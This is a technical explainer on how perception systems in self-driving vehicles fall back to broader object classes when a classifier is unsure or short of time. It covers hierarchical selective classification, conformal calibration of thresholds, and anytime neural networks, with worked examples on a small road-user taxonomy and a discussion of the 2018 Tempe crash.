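# Coarse fallback labels from class taxonomies when perception runs short of time or compute

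## Taxonomies, compute budgets and the labels a vehicle acts on

A coarse fallback label is a broad class, such as "pedestrian" or "road user", that a perception system returns instead of a more specific one, such as "child". A perception system is the software in a car or robot that turns camera images and other sensor data into a list of objects with positions and classes. The classes come from a taxonomy, a tree in which each class contains the classes below it. A system may fall back to a broader class because the image doesn't contain enough information to identify the specific one, or because the software ran out of time or computing power before it could do so. The subject combines two lines of machine-learning research, hierarchical classification and anytime prediction, with the engineering question of what a vehicle can safely do with only the broad class.

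### From a camera frame to a plan

When a frame from a forward camera shows a child standing at the kerb, the software first has to establish that something is there (detection), and where it is and how large (localisation). It then assigns the object a class (classification), links it to the same object in earlier frames to obtain a velocity (tracking), forecasts its path over the next few seconds (motion prediction), and chooses a path and speed for the vehicle (planning). A single neural network often does the first three steps at once.

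Autoware is an open-source software stack for self-driving vehicles. Its *Perception component reference implementation design* describes version 2.0.0, which can combine cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. In that set-up, a network draws labelled boxes on the camera image. Other code removes the ground from the lidar scan and groups the remaining points into clusters, and each cluster takes the class of the image box it falls into. A tracker merges the results of up to 12 detection channels, gives every object an identity and a velocity, and publishes its list ten times a second. A prediction module then computes likely paths from the lanes on the map. Planning receives the objects with their forecast paths and, separately, the obstacle points without class labels, so the car can stop for an object that no classifier recognises.

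First, the class adds an expectation about how an object will move. One prediction package on ROS Index, a public catalogue of robot software, has separate forecasting routines for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It assumes that vehicles follow lanes and pedestrians keep a roughly constant velocity, and it uses a mixture of the two for cyclists. The classes used for prediction are often already coarse. For one of its learned prediction models, Autoware merges truck, trailer and bus into "large vehicle". An older version of NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, the manual for a commercial driving toolkit, lists a vehicle of unknown type alongside car, truck and bus.

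The class also determines which driving rules apply. The module described in Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* plans a path around stopped objects in the road. It never steers around a pedestrian or bicycle within two metres of a crosswalk, because the automated vehicle should stop for someone about to cross. For a car, truck, bus or trailer, it runs different tests, mostly to judge whether it is parked, and uses clearances set for each class. In the documented settings, the minimum clearance for a car is 0.2 metres, or 0.7 metres if the car is parked and a door might open. ROS Index's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module* documents a companion module that uses an object's type to decide whether to stop for it and has a separate sideways margin for objects of unknown type.

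Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* that a classifier computes a probability for every class, but forecasting methods typically receive only the most likely one. In their example, a forecasting model handles a car well when it is labelled "car". If the same car is labelled "pedestrian", the forecast spreads out sharply, and the self-driving vehicle's planned path can change abruptly as a result.

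The label a vehicle gives an object can affect whether it predicts a collision. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle of Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software gave each object a goal based on its class: a "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a lane was expected to travel along that lane, while an "other" object had no goal and was treated as stationary. It also discarded an object's tracking history whenever the class changed. Her label changed among "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", so the software switched between predicting that she would stay still and that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not register a collision course until 1.2 seconds before impact.

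The correct label would have helped only if it had lasted. The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it could predict their path from observed velocity only while they stayed labeled "pedestrian" from one observation to the next. Uber later changed the software to keep using an object's earlier positions after its class changed.

### The running taxonomy

One small tree of road users serves as the example throughout:

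- object
  - vulnerable road user
    - pedestrian: adult, child
    - rider: cyclist, scooter rider
  - motor vehicle
    - light: car, van
    - heavy: truck, bus

The eight most specific classes (adult, child, cyclist, scooter rider, car, van, truck, bus) are the leaves. Any of the seven classes above them is a coarse label when a system returns it in place of a leaf. The root, "object", excludes nothing, so returning it amounts to abstaining, which means returning no class.

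For the child at the kerb, four of the fifteen classes are true: "child", "pedestrian", "vulnerable road user" and "object". Any of the other eleven is a hierarchical error, an answer that is neither the true leaf nor a class containing it. "Adult" is a hierarchical error and "pedestrian" is not, even though "adult" might seem closer to the truth. All hierarchical errors count equally, however serious, so labelling a child "van" counts the same as labelling a car "van".

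A classifier that always answered "object" would never make a hierarchical error, but it would be useless. An error rate therefore means little without specificity, which measures how far an answer narrows the possibilities. Specificity runs from 0 at the root to 1 at a leaf. Each step down this tree halves the number of remaining leaves, from eight to four to two to one, so a natural scale gives "vulnerable road user" a specificity of one third and "pedestrian" two thirds.

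In these terms, the woman in Tempe was an adult pedestrian. The label "other" was the root of the taxonomy, so it was correct but uninformative. "Vehicle" and "bicycle" were both hierarchical errors, although a rider and a pedestrian share the parent "vulnerable road user".

How specific a label must be depends on the vehicle's planner. Autoware's crosswalk rule treats pedestrians and bicycles alike, so the label "vulnerable road user" would be enough to apply it. A forecasting module with different routines for walking and cycling needs labels one level more specific. Autoware has a single pedestrian class, so its planning does not distinguish adults from children, but a planner that left extra room for a child who might run into the road would need that distinction.

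### Budgets, deadlines and exits

A deadline is the moment by which an answer must be ready. A budget is the time, or the number of operations, available for one prediction. The budget changes from one frame to the next, even though the vehicle's computer stays the same.

Crowded scenes take more computation. The processing time of Autoware's clustering pipeline grows with the number of lidar points and camera images, and the design documentation advises against using the pipeline where time is critical, except over a narrow range. Where a classifier runs once per detected object, thirty pedestrians take longer to classify than three. Other tasks also need the same processor. *Anytime-Lidar* (Soyyigit, Yao and Yun, 2022) gives the example of a jaywalker whose sudden appearance triggers urgent replanning, which takes computing resources away from detection. A processor that gets too hot also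 lowers its clock speed, so it completes fewer operations in the same time.

The vehicle's own speed moves the deadline as well. Chen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *TimelyNet*, set the deadline so that the vehicle issues a new control command each time it has travelled a fixed distance *d*. At constant speed *v* the time allowed is

*L* = min(*d*/*v*, *L*max),

where *L*max is an upper limit. If the vehicle accelerates at a rate *a*, the first term becomes (−*v* + √(*v*² + 2*ad*))/*a*, the time needed to cover *d* under that acceleration. With *d* at 1 metre and the limit at 100 milliseconds, a car at 5 metres per second gets the full 100 milliseconds, because it needs 200 to travel the metre. At 15 metres per second it gets 67.

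Chen and colleagues also compared two versions of one driving network in simulation, a fast one that took 45.4 milliseconds per decision and a larger, more accurate one that took 104.1. The larger network followed the planned route more closely than the fast one at 5 metres per second, but less closely at 15. This supports the general point that a faster vehicle has less time to decide, but the experiment measured steering, not classification, so it doesn't show how long a label may take.

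Software that is short of time may know its budget before it starts, or it may be interrupted at an unpredictable moment. *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) formalised both situations. For interruptions, the paper treats the budget *B* as a random quantity drawn jointly with the input *x*. The goal is to minimise the average loss over that joint distribution, E[*L*(*f*(*x*), *B*)], where *L* is the loss of the model *f*. Drawing the two jointly matters on the road because a crowded frame may be harder to classify and also leave less time to do it. A model that can stop at different budgets and give a usable answer at each is an anytime predictor.

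Huang and colleagues studied a known budget for a whole batch of images, which lets a program use less computation on easy images and more on hard ones. A vehicle has less freedom because it can't wait for a whole batch before processing a frame. Soyyigit and colleagues built a scheduler that works frame by frame. After the first processing stage finishes, it checks the time remaining and looks up the most accurate configuration of a lidar detector that fits. On their embedded computer, the remaining stages took between 30.9 milliseconds, at 67% of the full detector's accuracy, and 107.9 milliseconds for the full detector.

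Both situations rely on exits. An exit is a point partway through a neural network with its own classifier, which can produce an answer before the later layers have run. If the budget is known, the software chooses an exit in advance, and if it is interrupted, it returns the answer from the last exit it reached.

Huang and colleagues found two problems with adding early exits to ordinary networks. The early layers lack the features that summarise a whole image, so classifiers there perform poorly. Adding a single intermediate classifier to one standard network could also lower the accuracy of its final classifier by up to 7%. Their own architecture reduced both problems. They call the summarising features "coarse" in a different sense from coarse labels, referring to image scale. An early exit need not give a coarse label, because it can choose among the same leaves as the final classifier,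 though less accurately.

### Three terms from statistics

Error bounds for such systems depend on a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training. Engineers use these examples to compute a threshold, such as the confidence below which the system outputs a leaf's parent class instead of the leaf. The "calibration tables" of Soyyigit and colleagues, by contrast, record how long each configuration takes and how accurate it is.

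Data are exchangeable if reordering the examples does not change their joint distribution. Frames drawn at random from one pool of drives are roughly exchangeable, but calibration frames from dry summer days are not exchangeable with frames from a later drive in November rain.

A marginal guarantee is a bound that holds on average over all inputs, but not necessarily for each kind of input. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 objects, 50 of them children, and makes 10 hierarchical errors, 5 of them on children. The system satisfies a 1% bound even though its error rate for children is 10%.

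### Uncertainty and shortage of time

A classifier may return a coarse label because the image is ambiguous or because time is short, and the label alone doesn't show which. For a small figure 80 metres away at dusk, the network may run to its last layer with time to spare and still score "adult" and "child" almost equally. "Pedestrian" is then the sensible answer, and a closer view might improve it but a faster computer would not. The software may also return "pedestrian" for a child ten metres away in plain daylight, if other tasks have left it 20 milliseconds for that frame. It then stops at the network's first exit, which can separate pedestrians from riders but not children from adults, even though the image holds enough information for the leaf label "child".

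The first trigger depends on the classifier's scores, which can mislead. In a large public driving dataset from the company Lyft, Ivanovic and colleagues found that 2.1% of all road users changed class while under observation. A majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of these switches, so most were more than a brief flicker. Yet the recorded probabilities were nearly always close to 100% for a single class, so a fallback rule that waited for low confidence would probably have missed many of the objects that needed it. The researchers' own dataset, from Tokyo, came from a perception system with less extreme probabilities. On a separate test from the same region, that system's first choice was right 96.8% of the time, and the true class was among its first three choices 99.2% of the time. The true class was therefore its second or third choice in about three quarters of its mistakes.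 A coarse label could help in those cases only if the competing classes were near each other in the tree. One typical confusion was between bicycles and motorcycles, which plausibly would be.

The second trigger is a time limit, which can apply even when the scores show no doubt. The two triggers interact because an early exit tends to be less accurate and may also be less confident, so a shortage of time can show up as uncertainty. Many systems also exit early when confidence is high, but they do so to save computation and return a leaf label rather than a fallback. A practical test is to rerun the same frame offline with the full network. If the label changes from "pedestrian" to "child", and is right, the network needed more time. If the scores stay split, more computation of the same kind will not help, and the vehicle needs a better view or a plan that is safe for both classes.

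## Coarser labels chosen because the classifier is unsure

When a classifier is unsure, the simplest safeguard is to let it abstain. Selective classification adds a test that, for each input, either releases the classifier's answer or returns "don't know". Researchers had studied the idea for about 60 years when *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep networks. The paper's main test releases an answer only if the highest probability that the network gives to any class reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer answers and, in most cases, fewer errors among them.

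Geifman and El-Yaniv chose the threshold by binary search over labelled examples. At each candidate threshold, they counted the errors among the answered examples and computed the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a threshold set for at most 1% error, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

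*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) used 44 datasets to compare 18 methods for deciding when a classifier should answer. Some train the network with an extra "abstain" class, some train a separate output that decides when to answer, and some only apply a threshold to a trained network's scores. No method was best overall, and most did not differ from one another by a statistically significant amount. A plain threshold is therefore still a reasonable starting point.

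Abstaining discards information that the scores may still contain. Suppose a network gives the object at the kerb these probabilities for the eight leaves, and a program adds them up to get a probability for each coarser class:

- object 1.00
  - vulnerable road user 0.90
    - pedestrian 0.62: adult 0.38, child 0.24
    - rider 0.28: cyclist 0.20, scooter rider 0.08
  - motor vehicle 0.10
    - light 0.07: car 0.05, van 0.02
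    - heavy 0.03: truck 0.02, bus 0.01

With a threshold of 0.60, a plain selective classifier returns "don't know" because its highest-scoring leaf class is only at 0.38. The same scores put "pedestrian" at 0.62 and "vulnerable road user" at 0.90, both above the threshold.

### The most specific answer at a fixed accuracy

Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, turned this observation into an optimisation problem. A classifier may return any class in the taxonomy, and every answer except a hierarchical error counts as correct. The engineer fixes a minimum accuracy, and the goal is the classifier that gives the most information while meeting it. A correct answer at class *v* earns a reward of

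*r*(*v*) = log₂(all leaves) − log₂(leaves under *v*),

and a wrong answer earns nothing. In the running taxonomy, a correct leaf earns 3 bits, "pedestrian" 2, "vulnerable road user" 1 and the root 0.

Their algorithm, DARTS (Dual Accuracy Reward Trade-off Search), adds the same bonus λ to the reward of every class. It then returns the class with the largest value of (*r*(*v*) + λ) × *P*(*v*), where *P*(*v*) is the estimated probability that *v* contains the true leaf. With λ at 0, "adult" scores 3 × 0.38 = 1.14, "pedestrian" 2 × 0.62 = 1.24 and "vulnerable road user" 0.90, so DARTS answers "pedestrian". As λ grows, probability matters more relative to differences in reward. Above a λ of about 1.2 the answer becomes "vulnerable road user", and above 9 it becomes the root. A binary search over labelled data finds the λ at which the classifier just reaches the required accuracy.

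Deng and colleagues proved that this search converges to the best possible classifier when the class probabilities vary continuously from image to image, apart from values of exactly 0 or 1. If many images shared the same intermediate probability, a tiny change in λ could change all their labels at once and overshoot the target.

One test of DARTS used 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the underlying classifier had to choose a leaf, it was right 41.5% of the time. With the accuracy requirement set at 90%, DARTS returned a leaf for 28% of the images, a class between leaf and root for 55%, and the root for 17%. The percentages are of historical interest because the leaf classifier used hand-designed image features, which deep networks have since replaced. The experiment showed that a weak leaf classifier could still give correct and informative answers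 for most images.

*Combining Deep Universal Features, Semantic Attributes, and Hierarchical Classification for Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) describes two weaknesses of DARTS. Because the engineer sets only one overall accuracy, the algorithm can meet it by doing well on easy classes and neglecting hard ones. When the probability estimates are poor, the search may also need a very large λ, which pushes every answer towards the root. In the running taxonomy, the search range for a 1% error limit extends to λ = 297. At that value, "vulnerable road user" scores higher than the root only if its probability exceeds 0.9966.

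### The Climbing rule

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, proposed a simpler procedure, which they call Climbing. It works on any trained classifier that outputs leaf probabilities:

1. Correct the leaf probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities.
2. Add the leaf probabilities upwards to get a probability for every coarser class.
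3. Start at the most likely leaf.
4. While the current class has a probability below the threshold, move to its parent.
5. Return the class where the climb stops.

For the object at the kerb, the climb starts at "adult" (0.38). With a threshold of 0.60, it stops one step up, at "pedestrian" (0.62). With a threshold of 0.85, it stops at "vulnerable road user" (0.90), and with 0.95 it reaches the root. If the object is a child, "adult" is wrong, but the labels returned at all three thresholds are correct.

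Temperature scaling comes first because neural networks are often overconfident and summing the leaf probabilities can compound the error. If the probabilities above came from raw scores divided by 2, the same network without that correction would have given "adult" 0.57, "pedestrian" 0.80 and "vulnerable road user" 0.99. The climb would then have stopped at "vulnerable road user" even with a threshold of 0.95.

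Goren and colleagues calculate specificity, which they call "hierarchical coverage", as follows:

specificity(*v*) = 1 − log(leaves under *v*) / log(all leaves).

For the three answers above, the formula gives 1 − log 2 / log 8 = 2/3 for "pedestrian", 1 − log 4 / log 8 = 1/3 for "vulnerable road user" and 0 for the root. It is the reward in DARTS divided by its maximum, except that specificity also counts wrong answers, which get no reward in DARTS. A classifier that always returns a leaf therefore has a specificity of 1 no matter how often it is wrong. The formula also treats all leaves as equally likely beforehand, which they aren't on a road where most objects are cars.

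### Setting the threshold

A threshold of 0.85 does not guarantee 85% accuracy, because the probabilities are still estimates after temperature scaling. Goren and colleagues therefore compute the threshold from a calibration set. They use a technique from conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive error bounds from exchangeable data without assuming that the model is accurate.

For each calibration example, a program finds the smallest threshold at which Climbing would have given a correct answer. It does this by climbing from the most likely leaf until it reaches a class that contains the true one. If the calibration set included an object with the probabilities above, the result would depend on what the object really was:

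| True leaf | Wrong classes on the climb | Smallest correct threshold |
|---|---|---|
| adult | none | 0 |
| child | adult | just above 0.38 |
| cyclist or scooter rider | adult, pedestrian | just above 0.62 |
| car, van, truck or bus | adult, pedestrian, vulnerable road user | just above 0.90 |

The program sorts these values for all *n* calibration examples in ascending order and uses one of them as the threshold from then on. Which one follows from exchangeability. A new object also has a smallest correct threshold, and if it is exchangeable with the calibration examples, that value is equally likely to fall in any of the *n* + 1 positions among theirs. Ties aside, the probability that it is no larger than the *k*-th calibration value is therefore *k*/(*n* + 1). To make this at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted error rate, the program takes

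*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 calibration examples and a permitted error rate of 5%, *k* is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. If the 950th value is 0.87, the vehicle uses a threshold of 0.87, and the object at the kerb becomes a "vulnerable road user".

The size of the calibration set limits how strict the bound can be. With 999 examples, an error rate below 1 in 1,000 would require a rank above 999, so the threshold would have to be 1 and practically every answer would be the root. A bound of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 examples. At the lenient end, if the most likely leaf is already correct for 960 of the 999 examples, the 950th value is 0, so climbing always returns a leaf and accuracy ends up above the target.

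The 95% is the average accuracy over possible calibration sets. The true accuracy varies from set to set according to a Beta distribution, which Goren and colleagues use to calculate how far it may stray from the target. With 999 examples and a 95% target, it lies between roughly 94% and 96% for nine calibration sets in ten. Any three of the target, the margin, the confidence in that margin and the number of examples determine the fourth, so an engineer can calculate how much data to collect.

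The permitted error rate is also a share of all answers, including the root, which is never wrong. In ordinary selective classification, the error rate covers only the inputs the system answers. If Climbing returned the root for 60% of objects and made hierarchical errors on 5% of all objects, one in eight of its informative answers would be wrong. The guarantee is marginal, so those errors may fall mostly on one kind of road user.

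The bound still holds when the classifier's probabilities are poor, but the labels become less specific. The Lyft scores that Ivanovic and colleagues examined are an example of poor probabilities, because they were nearly always close to 100% for one class. If a classifier gives 0.99 to many of its wrong answers, the calibrated threshold has to rise above 0.99, and correct answers with slightly lower scores become coarser too.

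### Why a correct answer must stay correct

The derivation assumes that an answer is correct exactly when the threshold is at least the example's smallest correct threshold. This holds only if an example answered correctly at one threshold is also answered correctly at every higher one, a property Goren and colleagues call monotonicity in correctness. Climbing has this property because each class on the climb contains the one before, so once the climb reaches a class that contains the true leaf, every later class contains it too.

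An alternative rule, Max-Coverage, lacks the property. It returns the class with the highest specificity among those whose probability reaches the threshold, breaking ties by probability. ("Coverage" here means specificity.) With information gain as the reward, it is the same as a baseline that Deng and colleagues tested in 2012.

Suppose the true leaf is "cyclist" and the probabilities are cyclist 0.35, scooter rider 0.05, adult 0.30, child 0.25 and car 0.05. At a threshold of 0.30, Max-Coverage returns "cyclist", which is correct. At 0.50, no leaf qualifies and "rider" has only 0.40, so it returns "pedestrian" (0.55), which is wrong. At 0.60, it returns "vulnerable road user", which is correct. As the threshold rises, climbing returns "cyclist", then "rider", then "vulnerable road user", all of which are correct.

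This invalidates the threshold calculation. The smallest correct threshold for this example is 0, so the ranking counts it as correct at 0.50, but the answer is wrong at every threshold above 0.35 and up to 0.55. With enough such examples, the true error rate exceeds the permitted one. An engineer who wanted to keep Max-Coverage could instead rank each example by the highest threshold at which it still fails, but the answers would be coarser.

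### What the rules achieve on real classifiers

Goren and colleagues applied the rules to 1,115 vision models trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each model they varied the threshold, plotted the error rate against specificity and measured the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. On average, Climbing reduced the area by 14.9% compared with plain abstention, and Max-Coverage by 6.9%. On six models trained to recognise 10,000 species in a seven-level biological taxonomy, the reductions were 23.9% and 10.5%.

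Part of the 14.9% comes from temperature scaling, which the main comparison applied to Climbing but not to plain abstention or Max-Coverage. Climbing gained 12.5% and Max-Coverage 11.1% when all three methods used it, and 8.3% and 6.9% when none did. Climbing stayed ahead in both cases, but by much less than in the main comparison, so its guarantee is a stronger reason to choose it than its lead.

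The gain also depends on how errors are scored. A second comparison penalised errors less when the answer and the truth were close in the taxonomy. On the running taxonomy, the penalty would be 1/3 for calling a child "adult" and 1 for calling the child "van". Under this measure, climbing's advantage over plain abstention fell to 4.7%. This may be because coarse labels mostly prevent confusion between neighbouring classes, which the measure already penalises lightly.

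The researchers also tested how well the calibrated threshold meets a required accuracy. For every model they drew 1,000 random calibration sets of 5,000 images and compared the results with DARTS. The average specificity was:

| Required accuracy | DARTS | Calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 99.5% | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The two methods are almost equal at 90% and 95%, but DARTS falls behind when the requirement is strict, as expected from the 2017 criticism. It also missed the 99% target by an average of 0.63 percentage points, compared with 0.02 for the calibrated threshold. The 0.02 figure presumably describes the average over many calibration sets, since under the Beta distribution a single set of 5,000 would typically miss the target by about 0.1 points.

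Even the better method gives up a lot of detail at 99% accuracy. With 1,000 leaves, a specificity of 0.40 is equivalent to narrowing every image down to about 63 classes, and 0.22 to about 220. At 95%, the calibrated threshold narrows it down to about five. These results come from photographs of dogs, tools and furniture, so they can't be used to predict how specific a road-user classifier would be, but they suggest that the last few points of accuracy require giving up the most detail.

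Better training reduces this area. The largest reduction came from CLIP, which trains a network on images paired with captions. Models trained this way, with a classification layer added for ImageNet, had a median area 38% smaller than the same architectures trained without CLIP, although their accuracy was only 7.9% higher. Goren and colleagues suggest that captions teach broader concepts than class labels do, but note that the amount of training data could also explain the result.

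### Different costs and different groups

Later work has questioned whether every hierarchical error should count the same. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) assigns a penalty to each combination of answer and true leaf, then returns the class with the lowest expected penalty. An engineer could set a larger penalty for labeling a child "van" than for labeling a child "adult". Checking every class against every leaf is slow in a large taxonomy, so the method derives probability limits that rule out classes too unlikely to be the best answer, as well as the parent of any class that is likely enough. The choice still depends on the probabilities being right, since expected penalties alone don't guarantee an error rate.

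Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to losses that count some errors as worse than others. It guarantees a bound on the average loss instead of the share of wrong answers. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) tests a refinement of this method on a taxonomy with one level between the leaves and the root. Each answer is the most likely leaf, its parent or the root, as in Climbing. The loss is half the number of upward steps from the answer to the first class that contains the true label.

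The two kinds of bound allow different error rates. Under this cost, labelling a child "adult" counts as half an error, so an average cost of 5% would permit up to 10% hierarchical errors. This may partly explain why Goren and colleagues found that conformal risk control missed the required accuracies by more than either DARTS or their own method did.

Errors can still concentrate in one group of inputs. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by arranging the inputs, rather than the answers, in a tree. For each input, the program starts with the most specific group and moves to larger ones until it finds one for which calibration has established a bound. It then uses that group's threshold, or abstains if no group qualifies. To make all the bounds hold at the same time, the method divides the permitted chance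 of failure by the number of groups.

A vehicle could similarly use separate thresholds for frames taken at night and in rain, but not for children, because the software would have to identify an object as a child before it could choose the threshold.

### Answers that combine several classes

A single coarse label works well only if the likely leaves are close together in the taxonomy. A classifier that can't tell whether an object is a cyclist or a car has to return the root, even if it has ruled out every other class. It could instead return several classes. Conformal prediction does this with a prediction set, which is built to contain the true class at a stated rate, called its coverage. Each class in a taxonomy also defines a set, made up of the leaves below it, but most sets of leaves don't match any single class.

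*Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much larger answers become when each must be a single class from the taxonomy. The paper's first algorithm has this restriction and climbs from the most likely leaf, much like Climbing. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, its answers contained 44.7 leaves on average at 90% coverage. A second algorithm, which could combine up to three classes from anywhere in the taxonomy, reduced the average to 20.3. A method that ignored the taxonomy and could return any set of leaves averaged 1.9.

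On a dataset of 1,000 plant species, where the underlying classifier was right only 42% of the time, answers limited to one class in the taxonomy contained 521 species on average. For one photograph of bird's-foot trefoil, the answer was the root, which contains all 1,000 species. When up to three classes were allowed, the answer for the same photograph was three similar-looking species, including the right one.

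Mortier and colleagues' algorithm uses a random draw as it climbs the taxonomy. Moving up one level can raise the probability far above the threshold, so always returning the larger class would give more coverage than required. The algorithm therefore sometimes returns the last class below the threshold. With the probabilities for the object at the kerb and a threshold of 0.85, it would return "pedestrian" 18% of the time and "vulnerable road user" otherwise. This keeps the returned classes small on average. In a vehicle, however, two identical frames could receive different labels, and the software would have to record the draws so that an engineer could reproduce the labels.

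den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, let each answer mix leaves and coarser classes, and let the user choose between short answers and specific ones. The method considers many ways of cutting the taxonomy into non-overlapping classes that together contain every leaf. It calibrates a predictor for each cut. For a new image it runs all the predictors and keeps the answer with the lowest cost, which is the number of classes plus a weight times the number of leaves they contain.

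Picking the best-looking answer after the predictors have run can undermine the guarantee. Each predictor may be right 98% of the time, but if they fail on different images, the program can favour answers that omit the true class. Calibrating on the worst score that any predictor gives each example fixes this. All the answers then contain the true class simultaneously at the stated rate, so the guarantee holds whichever one the program selects.

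den Hengst and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a required coverage of 98%. They compared it with *Conformal Structured Prediction* (2024), which limits the number of classes in an answer and finds the best combination by integer programming. They also compared it with a simple fallback that builds a set of leaves and returns the smallest class containing them all:

| Method | Classes in the answer | Leaves they contain | Measured coverage |
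|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves only | 11.0 | 11 | 98.1% |
| One common class | 1.0 | 345 | 98.1% |
| Conformal Structured Prediction | 5.0 | 270 | 98.5% |
| Hierarchical Conformal Classification | 3.7 | 86 | 98.8% |
| The same without the correction | 1.7 | 35 | 93.2% |

The correction is necessary, because coverage fell almost five points below the requirement without it (last row). The figure of 345 leaves for a single common class shows how broad coarse labels can become, although ImageNet's classes are far more varied than road users. The researchers also judged 500 random examples themselves and preferred the mixed answers to plain sets of leaves in 71% of the image cases. They acknowledge that the test was biased because they knew which answers came from their own method.

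A driving system's planner would have to accept an answer such as "pedestrian or cyclist". Forecasting modules that select one routine per class, like the one in the ROS Index package, cannot handle such an answer. They would need to either forecast a path for each class in the answer or use the most specific class that contains them all.

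## Coarser labels chosen because time or compute is short

The methods for uncertain classifiers apply only after the network has finished. Climbing, for example, needs a probability for every leaf, so "pedestrian" takes as long to produce as "child". To save time, a system has to run less of the network. This usually lowers accuracy, but a coarse label recovers some of the loss because coarse classes are easier to tell apart.

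### What a coarse answer costs

The last layer of a typical classifier multiplies every input feature by one weight per class. With 1,000 features, scoring the eight leaves of the running taxonomy takes 8,000 multiplications, and scoring the four classes one level up takes 4,000. The rest of the network takes far more computation. One network that Lee and Shin (2018) considered in *Anytime Neural Prediction via Slicing Networks Vertically* needs 1.6 billion operations per image, so scoring the four broader classes instead would save less than 0.001% of the work.

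The saving is larger when groups of classes have their own layers. The lidar detector that Soyyigit and colleagues adapted has six detection heads, each a small stack of layers for objects of similar size. For example, one head detects pedestrians and traffic cones, and another detects buses and trucks. Together the heads take about 59 milliseconds per scan, 46% of the total processing time. When the earlier layers run in full, each head after the first adds 7 to 10 milliseconds. A detector like this could save significant time by using one head for a broad class instead of several for specific classes.

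### Hierarchical anytime prediction

Lee and Shin combined coarse labels with limited budgets in a task they named hierarchical anytime prediction. It starts from one large network that contains *K* sub-networks, numbered from the smallest (*k* = 1) to the full network (*k* = *K*). Each image has *D* correct labels, from the leaf (*d* = 1) to the broadest class in use (*d* = *D*). For a photograph of an albatross, these could be "albatross", "pelagic bird", "seabird", "aquatic bird" and "bird". Every pair of sub-network and level gets its own classifier, *f*ₖ,d, and training minimises the average over all images *x* of

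Σₖ Σd *L*(*y*d, *f*ₖ,d(*x*)),

where *y*d is the correct label at level *d* and *L* is a loss such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.

Suppose the smallest sub-network gives the child at the kerb a probability of 0.24 for "child", 0.62 for "pedestrian" and 0.90 for "vulnerable road user". Its losses at the three levels are 1.43, 0.48 and 0.11, about 2.0 in total. If a larger sub-network gives 0.60, 0.85 and 0.97, its losses total about 0.7. Training adjusts the shared weights to reduce the combined loss of 2.7. More than half of that loss comes from the smallest sub-network's leaf classifier, whose output a vehicle might never use.

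The engineer chooses a level for each budget after training, from measured error rates. Suppose a road-user network with three sub-networks had these errors:

| Sub-network | Eight leaves | Four classes ("pedestrian", "rider", "light", "heavy") | Two classes ("vulnerable road user", "motor vehicle") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Medium | 18% | 7% | 2% |
| Full | 9% | 3% | 1% |

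With an error limit of 10%, the small sub-network would choose between the two broadest classes, the medium one would choose among four, and the full network would return a leaf. The error stays below the limit at every budget, and the labels become less specific as the budget shrinks.

This scheme gives every image at a given budget the same level of detail. When time is short, a clearly visible child is labeled "vulnerable road user", even if the small sub-network already gave "child" a high probability. When time is plentiful, a figure at dusk gets a leaf label that the scores barely support. A system could instead choose the level for each image by climbing the taxonomy based on the small sub-network's own probabilities, but a threshold calibrated on the full network may not work for a smaller one.

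Separate classifiers for each level can also contradict one another. The leaf classifier may predict "adult" while the classifier one level up predicts "rider". If a vehicle acted on "rider" in one frame and "adult" in the next, the object's class would change between frames, as happened in Tempe. Climbing avoids such contradictions between levels because it only moves from a leaf to the classes that contain it.

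### Thin networks and shallow ones

An anytime predictor needs smaller networks inside the large one. The usual way to make them is to attach exits at different depths, so that the smallest sub-network consists of the first few layers. Lee and Shin instead kept all the layers and made each one narrower. They started from ResNeXt, whose blocks send their input through many parallel branches and add up the results. With *K* sub-networks, sub-network *k* keeps the first *k*/*K* of the branches in every block, so the smallest of eight keeps one eighth of them.

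The sub-networks can't share the settings that rescale features between layers to a standard mean and spread, because a sum over fewer branches has a different spread. When all eight sub-networks shared these settings, the thinnest one misclassified more than 70% of the images in CIFAR-10. With its own settings, which add few parameters, its error fell to 12.9%.

Lee and Shin compared the two designs on CIFAR-10, training the sub-networks both separately and jointly. The errors of the smallest sub-networks, two of them worked out from the differences that the paper reports, were:

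| Smallest sub-network | Trained alone | Trained jointly with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow (few layers) | 19.9% | about 25.0% |
| Thin (few branches) | about 11.7% | 12.9% |

A few early layers made a poor classifier even when trained for nothing else, and joint training lowered their accuracy by another five points. It lowered the thin sub-network's accuracy by only about one point. Both comparisons suggest that depth matters more than width when computation is limited, at least for small images and networks of this type.

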